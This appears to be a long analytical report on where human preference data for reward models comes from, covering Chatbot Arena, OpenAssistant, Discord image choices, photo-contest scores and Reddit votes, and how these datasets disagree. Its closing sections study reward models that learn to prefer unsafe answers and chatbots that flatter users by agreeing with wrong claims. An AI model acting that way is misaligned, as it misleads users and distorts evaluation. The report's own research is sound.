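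In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025. The left answer won 34% of them and the right answer 35%, 17% were ties, and in 15% the voter rejected both answers. Pick-a-Pic has no equivalent to this last option. Rejecting both isn't a preference label, because the voter is comparing the answers with their own standard and not with each other.

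Since May 2025 visitors have also been able to vote, ask a follow-up question and vote again on two new models. Both new models receive the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, but one session reached 118 votes. Later votes measure something slightly different, because each model has to continue from another model's answer. Google's Gemini models, for instance, won less often in later rounds, though the drop was smaller when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models.

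### Who votes, and on what?

Arena describes its voters as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no breakdown. Their prompts suggest a technically minded group. In LMArena's analysis of data from mid-2025, 26% of new prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and the platform's classifier labelled 37% as hard. Slightly more than half were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages. Classifier labels call for some caution, though, because the share of prompts classed as testing whether models follow instructions fell sharply when LMArena switched to a stricter classifier.

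The public logs identify voters only by a scrambled code based on their network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.8 million blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The votes came from 491,867 codes, an average of fewer than four votes per code. But the most active 1% of codes supplied 22% of the votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Colleagues may share an address and one person may use several, so codes correspond only roughly to people.

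Voting is also voluntary, so the data reflect who comes to the site and who then decides to vote, as Fradkin and colleagues point out. Arena had shown visitors tens of millions of pairs by the time it had collected 3 million votes, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. Most pairs therefore received no vote. This can bias the results, because people may not skip votes at random. Suppose equal numbers of visitors prefer X and Y, but a mistake in X's answer annoys Y's supporters, so they vote 20% of the time while X's supporters vote 10% of the time. Y then receives two-thirds of the votes. Pick-a-Pic requires a judgement before showing another image, which reduces this kind of selection but also collects clicks from people with no opinion.

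Users who do vote want different things. Fradkin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the votes and found that accuracy was the most valued feature of an answer, but voters differed widely in how much weight they gave it and in their taste for length and tables. They then simulated a service that chooses among ten models' answers. It would beat the best single model 54% of the time if it used only the prompt, and 65% of the time if it also used the user's tastes. These figures are predictions from the fitted model, not results of a live test, but they suggest that much of what looks like noise in pooled votes is real disagreement between users. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to average that disagreement away.

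Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues analyzed repeated matchups between the same unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average of 17.1%. The rise remained after they controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who joined earlier. Yet among people who picked a winner in 2024, the share who picked the stronger model stayed flat. Researchers can therefore pool choices of a winner collected years apart with some confidence, but they need to record when "both are bad" votes were cast.

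### Careless and coordinated votes

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, reported that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that people come for free access to the models and have no particular incentive to vote carefully. To test how much careless voting could matter, they replaced 10% of about 55,000 public votes with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose five places on the leaderboard, one fell five and one did not move.

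Zhao and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and had no way to estimate the true share of careless votes. Noise also affects leaderboard ranks more easily than a reward model's scores. A little noise is enough to reorder models that are almost equally good, and the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data. Random votes mostly shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, as random clicking by paid raters does.

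Coordinated voting may be worse because it pushes in one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that it could also move models several places in the rankings if it made up a tenth of the votes.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Arena used commercial tools to detect bots, limited the number of daily votes from each network address, compared each voter's pattern of ratings with the historical pattern, and thinned out the most common prompts. Zhao and colleagues object that these defences are better at stopping bots than at telling a thoughtful person from a bored one. Arena also can't check whether voters agree on the same item, which is the usual check for paid raters, because each prompt receives only one vote.

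Low agreement might not mean careless voting, even when each prompt gets several votes. Zhao and colleagues recruited four motivated computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students worked from written criteria and could take as much time as they wanted, but their agreement was still poor, with a kappa of at most 0.27 on any criterion and sometimes below zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking instead whether a voter's overall ranking of the models resembles other people's. This could work for heavy voters, but the typical voter casts too few votes for it to reveal much.

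### Models built to win votes

The companies whose models compete on Arena also influence the data. They can submit unreleased models under code names and buy evaluations from Arena. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least 20% of battles to include only such models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the model's developer.

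*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized this arrangement. According to a summary by Cohere, an AI company that took part in the research and develops its own models, the main objection is that private testing and more frequent sampling gave some companies an unfair edge, because they could try many versions and had more chances to tune their models to Arena. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the benefit is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On Arena's scale, 11 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to about 52%.

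That reply addresses the luck in picking the best of many noisy scores but not tuning, which matters more for anyone who wants to train on the votes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recalls that the version of Meta's Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. If developers keep learning what Arena's voters like and submitting models tuned to it, more and more of the answers in the data will come from such models. The two answers in each comparison will also differ less in features that every developer has adopted, so the votes will be weaker evidence of whether people want those features.

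### Volunteers for a cause

OpenAssistant's volunteers were also unpaid, but they worked mostly on other people's questions. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages for an open dataset. The project divided the work into small tasks: writing opening prompts, continuing conversations as either the user or the assistant, rating messages for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, and ranking alternative replies from best to worst. Several people ranked each set of replies, and the researchers merged their rankings with a voting rule.

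These rankings resemble paid labels in some respects. They were largely third-party, and the project's guidelines told contributors that replies should be polite, helpful, concise and safety-aware. The project also awarded points for completed tasks and kept daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards. Writers earned extra points if others ranked their replies highly and could lose points if others marked them as spam. A second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", helped moderators find people whose messages attracted complaints. Contributors were thus motivated by a mixture of belief in the project, enjoyment and the wish for a high score.

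What contributors wanted to do didn't always match what the project needed. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the organizers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 were still a single prompt waiting in the lottery. The organizers had to offer more points for replying as the assistant, whereas a company can assign that work to paid raters. Replying took more effort, although many contributors said they enjoyed it most.

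Unusually, Kilcher and colleagues asked their volunteers about themselves, in a survey announced on the project's Discord channel. The 270 respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project, so the project reached beyond the usual programmers. But the respondents were only 2% of the contributors, and active Discord members were the most likely to see the survey and respond. This bias also affects the finding that over 95% were glad to have taken part, since people who gave up in frustration had probably left.

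A small number of "power users" supplied a large part of the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that it probably over-represents their values and interests. A popular presenter can also shift a volunteer dataset in ways no one planned. Spanish is the second most common language after English, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to promotion by well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community.

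The rankings were also less useful for training than the project had hoped. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers written by the model it wanted to improve, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other people, partly because the project needed those rankings anyway for quality control. Models that OpenAssistant trained with the resulting reward model did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this was at least partly because the reward model had learned from rankings of human replies but was then used to score replies written by a model.

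## What do scraped community ratings measure?

Arena's voters and OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were judging outputs for someone. Scraped ratings come from people who were asking a bot to touch up a picture, voting in a photo contest or upvoting a good answer about baking. Researchers later decided to count these acts as preferences.

### An image sent back for refinement

Some of the researchers who built the first Human Preference Dataset (HPD v1) later hired the labelers for HPD v2. For HPD v1, they downloaded about seven weeks of chat history from the "dreambot" channels on Stability AI's Discord server (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*). A user would type a prompt, and the bot would reply with several images, usually four. The user could then send one of them back with the same prompt to get refined versions of it. These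 messages had a fixed format, so a simple program could find every image that a user had sent back. The researchers recorded each of these images as preferred and the rest of its batch as rejected.

The dataset contains 98,807 images and 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, each of whom made at most 267 choices. Each choice identifies one preferred image without ranking the others, so the dataset yields 73,602 pairs of a preferred image and a rejected one.

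These labels have the advantage of being first-party, from users who were neither paid nor trying to please a researcher. But asking for a refinement isn't quite the same as choosing the best image. A user might send back the picture with the best composition and a mangled hand, hoping the bot would fix the hand. The data would also leave out a user who was delighted with the first batch, saved a picture and left, and one who hated all four pictures and typed a new prompt.

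Wu and colleagues asked other people to guess which image the user had picked. They were right 42.0% of the time, against 26.1% for random guessing. To compare this with a choice between two images, suppose the guessers find the right image w times as attractive as each of the other three, and choose each image in proportion to its attractiveness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Then w / (w + 3) = 0.42, so w is about 2.17, and the same people would pick the right image from a pair 2.17 / 3.17 = 68% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues' friends and coworkers scored 68.0% when they predicted choices in Pick-a-Pic. The scoring rules differ, so the near-exact match is partly luck, but these results don't suggest that scraped choices are harder for outsiders to predict than choices collected on purpose.

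Wu and colleagues warn that experienced users wrote many of the prompts, using wording that was tuned to get the most out of Stable Diffusion and that differs from ordinary language. They also warn that the choices may reflect the taste of whoever was active on that server.

### A score in a photo contest

The website dpchallenge.com runs photography contests on set themes, and its members score the entries from 1 to 10. In 2012 Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin scraped 255,530 of the photographs and their scores for the Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) dataset. Each photograph had about 210 votes on average, whereas most preference datasets have one label per comparison.

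A contest score measures how good a photograph is as an entry on its theme. Two scores from the same contest work rather like a preference label, with the theme as the prompt, but two scores from different contests don't. Murray and colleagues found that photographs in contests on unpleasant themes such as fear generally got lower scores. Suppose a photograph scores 5.2 in a contest on fear where the average is 4.6, and another scores 5.5 in a contest on skylines where the average is 5.9. The fear photograph is a strong entry and the skyline a weak one, but anyone who compares only the raw scores will conclude that the skyline is the better picture.

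Murray and colleagues criticized earlier work for taking aesthetic scores at face value. They kept the full distribution of votes for each photograph because photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

The best-known model trained on AVA, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, uses neither the theme nor the spread of the ratings. Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the non-profit LAION, built it in 2022. It scores images without using a prompt, so it is cruder than a reward model. LAION used it to pick out attractive images from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the selection. Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated images.

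Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor and worked out how Schuhmann had made it. Their sources included code, a blog post and an unlisted video that they found by searching LAION's Discord server. He had trained it on three datasets:

| Dataset | Images (share of total) | Average ratings per image | Who gave the scores | What a score meant |
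|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 (60%) | 210.1 | Members of dpchallenge.com | Quality relative to a contest theme |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 (34%) | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts | Quality in general |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 (6%) | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts | Quality in general |

Only AVA consists of scraped ratings. For Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, volunteers used a Discord bot to generate images and rate them, knowing that the ratings would go into a dataset. LAION's own volunteers rated the logos to teach the predictor about images that contain text. LAION described all the scores as answers to one question, how much people liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10, but nobody had asked AVA's voters that question.

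The mixture also gave some people far more influence than others. Schuhmann averaged the scores for each image and included each dataset once, so a photograph with 210 votes counted as much as a generated image with one rating. On average, a Simulacra rating carried about as much weight as 175 AVA votes. The 50 most active Simulacra volunteers gave 87.4% of that dataset's ratings. If those ratings were spread evenly over the images, these 50 people largely determined the scores for about 30% of the predictor's training images. Adding the 18 logo raters brings this to 68 people and more than a third of the training images.

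Schuhmann kept the simple architecture because its results looked best to him, and he weighted the datasets to suit what he called his "subjective taste". He invited others to improve on his work and seems to have expected that someone would.

### What the predictor favoured

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painting. They focused on images scoring 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. Only 177 of the museum's images met it, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

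Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the pictures on WikiArt but 73% of those above the cut-off. The predictor put 208 of the 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, above the cut-off, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

The audit also compared the captions of images scoring above and below 6.5 among the 1.2 billion images in LAION's own selection. Captions of images above 6.5 mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians more often than chance would predict, and men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often.

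Taylor and colleagues see in this an imperial, a realist and a male gaze, which they trace to English-speaking photographers, Western AI enthusiasts and Schuhmann himself. The numbers above seem to support the realist part, which also fits a training set made mostly of photographs. The evidence for the imperial part is weaker, because no Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 items of European sculpture and decorative art did. The museum's collections differ in how many flat pictures they hold, and a predictor that gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures will give a photograph of a vase a lower score wherever the vase came from. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. The caption results have a similar weakness, because the predictor never saw the captions. It may give higher scores to pictures of women, or to the sort of polished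 portrait photography whose captions happen to mention women.

We also don't know how much of what the audit found came from misreading the contest scores. To find out, someone would have to retrain the predictor with each AVA score adjusted for its contest's average and repeat the audit.

In the one test of the predictor against real choices, Wu and colleagues used it to guess which image Discord users had sent back. It was right 31.4% of the time, which is better than chance but far below the 42.0% that people managed. Contest scores and volunteers' ratings are therefore a rather weak guide to which of four pictures someone wants for a particular prompt, whatever they show about attractive pictures in general.

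### A net vote on a comment

For text, the usual source is the vote counts on Reddit, a site divided into topic forums called subreddits. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 of them, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, which serves as the prompt. Stanford's dataset card defines a comment's score as

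score = 1 + upvotes − downvotes,

and the comment with the higher score is usually the preferred one. Usually, but not always, because comments posted earlier have had longer to collect votes. Roughly speaking,

expected net votes = number of views × (upvotes per view − downvotes per view).

Suppose an early comment gets 1,000 views and net upvotes equal to 5% of its views, while a later one gets 400 views and net upvotes equal to 10%. The early comment scores 50 and the later one 40, even though the later one got twice as many net upvotes per view.

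SHP therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the later one. (One line of the card reverses this order, but the time field in the data shows that the higher-scoring comment came later.) If the later comment had fewer views and still scored higher, readers must have liked it more. SHP would leave out the pair above. If 15% of the later comment's viewers had upvoted it, it would have won by 60 to 50 despite having fewer views, and SHP would include the pair.

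The weak point is the assumption that a later comment gets fewer views. Reddit can rank comments by score as well as by age, so a late comment that gets a few lucky upvotes may move up the page and collect more views than an earlier one. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Luck also matters. According to research cited in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links when they were first submitted.

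The rule also means that the winner of every SHP pair was posted later than the loser, or at the same time, so wording typical of later comments will predict winning. For example, a comment that begins "as others have said" is probably late, and a reward model could learn to score that phrase highly even if no reader cared about it.

### Counting votes is not comparing

A net vote also differs from a preference label in a more basic way that no rule about timing can remove, because nobody in SHP chose between the two comments. Some readers voted on only one, some on both, and most presumably on neither. A score of 2 may mean that one person liked the comment, or that 101 people liked it and 100 disliked it.

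Adding up votes also makes preferences look stronger than they are. If 55% of readers prefer comment X to another comment, and we recorded each reader's choice separately, a reward model would learn a score gap of 0.20, as before. But a dataset like SHP records only which comment got more votes. If 200 of these readers each upvote the comment they prefer, X gets more votes about 93% of the time, leaving ties aside. A model trained on many pairs like this one would learn a gap of about 2.6, which reflects how often X wins the vote rather than how many readers prefer it.

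The card accurately calls SHP's labels "collective" preferences, in contrast to the individual preferences in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, but this difference is easy to forget once both datasets are in the same format. A reward model can then be unable to distinguish a narrow majority on Reddit from near-unanimity among paid raters.

### Votes that follow votes

Scores on Reddit are public, so people may vote for a comment because others have, rather than judging it for themselves. We can't tell from ordinary voting data whether they do this, since a comment with a high score may keep gaining votes because it is good.

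Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how existing votes affect later ones with a randomized experiment on a news site that they could not name. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted further downvotes, but it also led sympathetic readers to upvote the comment to correct it, and the two effects cancelled out.

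At least part of the fake votes' effect came from changing people's opinions rather than from bringing different people out to vote. Sean Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his own website, explains that the team could follow the same users over time and see when they abstained. The manipulated comments drew more votes, but the researchers found little sign that they drew a more positive type of voter, and the share of upvotes changed within groups of users.

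Users cast 308,515 votes on these comments (UPI, 2013), or about three per comment, so a 25% rise in the average score is less than one vote. In SHP, where a lead of one vote is enough to make a pair, that could change which of two closely scored comments is preferred, but it could hardly turn a comment that readers disliked into a clear favourite. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, whereas those on economics and IT did not. SHP's forums are mostly for practical or academic questions, so the figure for politics may overstate the problem there.

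Experiments on Reddit itself produced somewhat different results. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) cast random votes on posts. One upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%, so Reddit's users did not fully correct unfair downvotes. The upvote also raised a post's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 24.6%. Part of the mechanism may differ because, as *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) points out, the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments only by time, while on Reddit a vote also affects where an item appears. An upvote on Reddit can therefore raise a post's score both by influencing the people who see it and by making it visible to more people.

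SHP's time-order rule does not correct for herding, because a late comment can benefit from an early upvote just as an early comment can. Stanford's researchers warn that their labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted without seeing the score, and that models trained on SHP may not carry over to settings where the score is hidden.

### Newer datasets built from votes

Researchers have continued to build datasets from community ratings despite these problems. Stanford has since released *SHP-2*, which has more than a million examples and adds data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

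The most careful of the newer datasets is for fiction. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people post a premise and others write stories about it. They built 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, with four main safeguards:

- Both stories must have at least 10 upvotes.
- The loser must trail by at least 25% of the winner's upvotes.
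- The winner must be the later story, as in SHP.
- Longer stories must win no more often than shorter ones. They had won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until the two were balanced.

The second rule offers some protection against herding because the winner needs about a third more upvotes than the loser. The average boost of 25% that Muchnik and colleagues measured would not be enough to separate two otherwise equal stories, but a larger boost could still separate them.

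To test whether the safeguards helped, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on less filtered data. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the time rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. One trained on 1.03 million pairs with the time rule but no length balancing reached 70%, and in most cases it strongly preferred the longer story. Training on the much smaller filtered set gave higher accuracy than either, and the best model trained on it, which was also larger, reached 78%. The comparison favours the filtered set, however, because the test pairs had passed through the same filters. A model that learned to prefer longer stories was bound to do badly on a test from which the researchers had removed that pattern. The result shows that the filters change what the model learns, but it does not show that the filtered votes are closer to literary merit.

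The model performed worse outside Reddit. It was used to pick the best and worst stories from sets written by language models, and paid readers preferred the "best" story to the "worst" only 57% of the time.

For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange by randomly choosing two answers with different net votes. They describe no rule about which answer was posted first, so older answers presumably win some pairs only because more people saw them. They also count the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. That acceptance is a first-party label from the one person who knows what the question was for, but it gets the same weight as any other user's upvote.

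SHP's makers think a bigger lead in score makes a better label. They found that training on fewer pairs, in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, gave better predictions on most of the cooking forum's test pairs. Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from bigger leads. Models trained on leads of one or two votes did about 5 points worse than models trained on leads of 11 or more on one outside benchmark, and about 4 points better on another. These findings are compatible, because a large lead may be a more reliable sign of what a forum's voters like without being a more reliable sign of what other people like.

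Reddit votes are now also used to evaluate reward models. *EnGRICH* (2026), which presents a method for training reward models with people's written critiques, uses LitBench's pairs both for training and as one of seven tests. When a paper like this reports accuracy on creative writing, the score partly measures how well the model predicts Reddit votes.

### Who agreed to it?

Pick-a-Pic's users had to consent to the release of their choices before using the app. Scraping skips this step, and it usually involves both the people who made the content and the people who judged it.

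According to the audit by Taylor and colleagues, neither the photographers nor the voters in AVA consented. The raters for LAION-Logos probably knew what they were contributing to, but the people whose images they rated did not. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions is the only one of the predictor's three datasets in which both the image makers and the raters consented, and they were the same people.

HPD v1 had no ethics review, on the grounds that the Discord messages were public. In its documentation, Wu and colleagues give conflicting answers about whether the dataset relates to people. They first say it does, because users wrote the prompts and made the choices, but later say it doesn't. They replaced usernames with anonymous codes and left out pictures based on users' own uploads, but note that the prompts may contain sensitive information, such as religious beliefs.

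With Reddit data, the concern is more about ownership. SHP publishes only vote totals, so it doesn't expose individual voters, but it reproduces what commenters wrote. Stanford's researchers say they followed Reddit's terms for automated access and had no direct contact with the company. Under those terms, users own their comments and the licence to copy them can be revoked. Fein and colleagues wrote to Reddit before releasing LitBench but had received no reply when they submitted the paper. For the test set, they published only the comments' identification numbers, with code to fetch the text from Reddit, so a writer who deletes a story in effect withdraws it from the set. The training set came from a copy that someone had already posted online under an open licence, and writers can't withdraw their stories from it in this way.

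## How far do existing datasets disagree?

Developers often merge preference datasets from several sources to get more labels. This makes most sense if the raters in each dataset want roughly the same things from an answer. Movva and colleagues compared seven widely used datasets and found agreement on a few points and opposite preferences on many others.

They concentrated on five of the seven datasets: Chatbot Arena votes, Reddit comment pairs (in the newer SHP-2 version), Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed questions with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because people may choose between those responses based on correctness. The results therefore cover advice, opinion, creative writing and conversation, and preferences may well differ less between the datasets for code.

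### Finding features without guessing them

Researchers usually pick a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and test whether people prefer it. This approach misses preferences that nobody thought to test, so Movva and colleagues derive the features from the data.

They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers. For each dataset, they then trained a separate sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features, most of which are zero for any given example. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were nonzero for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and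 negative when the second does.

Next, to find out what each feature stood for, they showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values of the feature and asked it to describe the difference in a few words. They repeated this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions, then had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, apply each one to 300 new pairs. They kept the best description only if GPT-5 mini's judgements correlated with the feature's actual values. In the five main datasets, between 22 and 31 features passed.

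Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicts the choice:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count).

The last term holds length constant, so a feature can't look popular merely because longer answers have more of it. Each effect is the first answer's win rate when it has more of the feature, minus its win rate when the second answer has more. The answers were in random order, so the two win rates should add up to about 100%. An effect of −31 points therefore means the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%.

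The first two steps don't use the labels, so they find only a dataset's measurable preferences. The regression then finds which of those preferences the raters express. For example, Arena's answers often differ in whether they offer several options or one polished piece, but voters showed no preference for either. Only 7 of Arena's 22 features predicted votes reliably, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment was the largest of the datasets, and a larger sample makes weak preferences easier to detect, so this difference doesn't mean that its annotators cared about more features.

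The features capture much of what a reward model can learn from some datasets, but less from others. Movva and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On Arena, the features achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so any list of what its raters liked omits most of what a reward model can learn from their choices. The researchers found similar features when they repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model, and again with a different random starting point.

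Some of Community Alignment's annotators also explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random.

### Shared tastes and opposite ones

The table gives selected results from Movva and colleagues' published lists. The last column shows how often the two answers differed in the feature.

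| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Hedges with disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 | 22% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
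| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informs instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
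| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving guidance | +3 | 11% |

In nearly every dataset, raters like answers that address the question directly, and they usually like structured formatting. But PRISM's participants slightly preferred a single general answer without lists or steps (+5), and Arena's voters slightly disliked direct answers that left out all commentary and small talk (−6).

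The short descriptions can also mislead. On Reddit, one feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raises the win rate by 29 points, while another described as detailed answers of several sentences lowers it by 10. The autoencoder presumably learned two different features that GPT-5 described in similar words. Movva and colleagues advise treating the descriptions as a starting point for reading the examples.

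Each dataset had its own features, so to compare datasets, the researchers chose 12 features general enough to occur in several of them. They had GPT-5 mini mark which answer had more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then repeated the regression.

On many of these features, preferences in Reddit and Arena ran opposite to those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit's voters favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked such answers.

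Some of these reversals are more certain than others. The researchers accepted features that varied in as few as 5% of 10,000 pairs, or 500 pairs. With that many pairs, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so a small positive effect in one dataset and a small negative one in another might reflect chance, but an effect of 20 or 30 points would not.

### Refusals, and 1,000 reversed votes

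Arena voters' strongest preference was against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters almost always chose the unsafe answer. Avoiding sexual or intimate content also put an answer at a 14-point disadvantage, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

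HH-RLHF's crowd workers tended to have the opposite preference on violent and illegal requests. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, fulfilling a harmful request lowered an answer's score by 34 points.

Merging such datasets can produce a reward model that reflects neither group's preferences. A refusal wins about 34.5% of the time among Arena voters and 57% among HH-RLHF's workers. If refusals in the two datasets are treated as the same feature, and each dataset contributes an equal number of similar pairs, the overall win rate is about 46% and the reward model learns to score refusals 0.17 points lower than other responses. Trained on Arena's votes alone, it would score them 0.64 points lower, and on HH-RLHF's labels alone, 0.28 points higher.

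Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes alone and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, while scores on the benchmark's other parts, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

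This experiment changed the labels while keeping the prompts and answers fixed, so it shows that the votes themselves made the model unsafe. The two Arena releases contained about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small part of the data caused much of the harm. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The reversed labels also record the researchers' view of how a model should respond to a toxic request rather than any voter's preference, much as paid labels reflect the buyer's written guidelines. Reversing the labels therefore makes sense for building a safe chatbot, but not for studying what Arena's visitors want.

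The same 1,000 swaps also reordered Arena's vote-based leaderboard. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its chance of beating a model it had been tied with from 50% to about 66%.

### Disagreement within one dataset

A dataset's average can hide disagreement among its raters. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varied from person to person. Annotators disagreed most about formatting. Using prose instead of lists had the most negative effect on preference of any feature in the dataset, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose. This preference varied with age, education and gender, while reactions to answers about sustainability varied with country and politics.

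Movva and colleagues then let a model learn individual annotators' formatting preferences from up to 16 of their conversations. This improved its AUC by only 1.1% at most, but they deliberately personalized just one harmless feature and no political ones.

### Do raters reward agreement with the user?

A chatbot can learn to flatter if its reward model scores agreement more highly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. They argue that agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt, so counting agreeable answers isn't enough to measure sycophancy.

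The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, leaving about 42,000. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each claim using labels such as valid, invalid, contested and unsupported, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. Community Alignment's annotators chose one answer out of four, so each choice gives three pairs.

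| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More minus less | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% |

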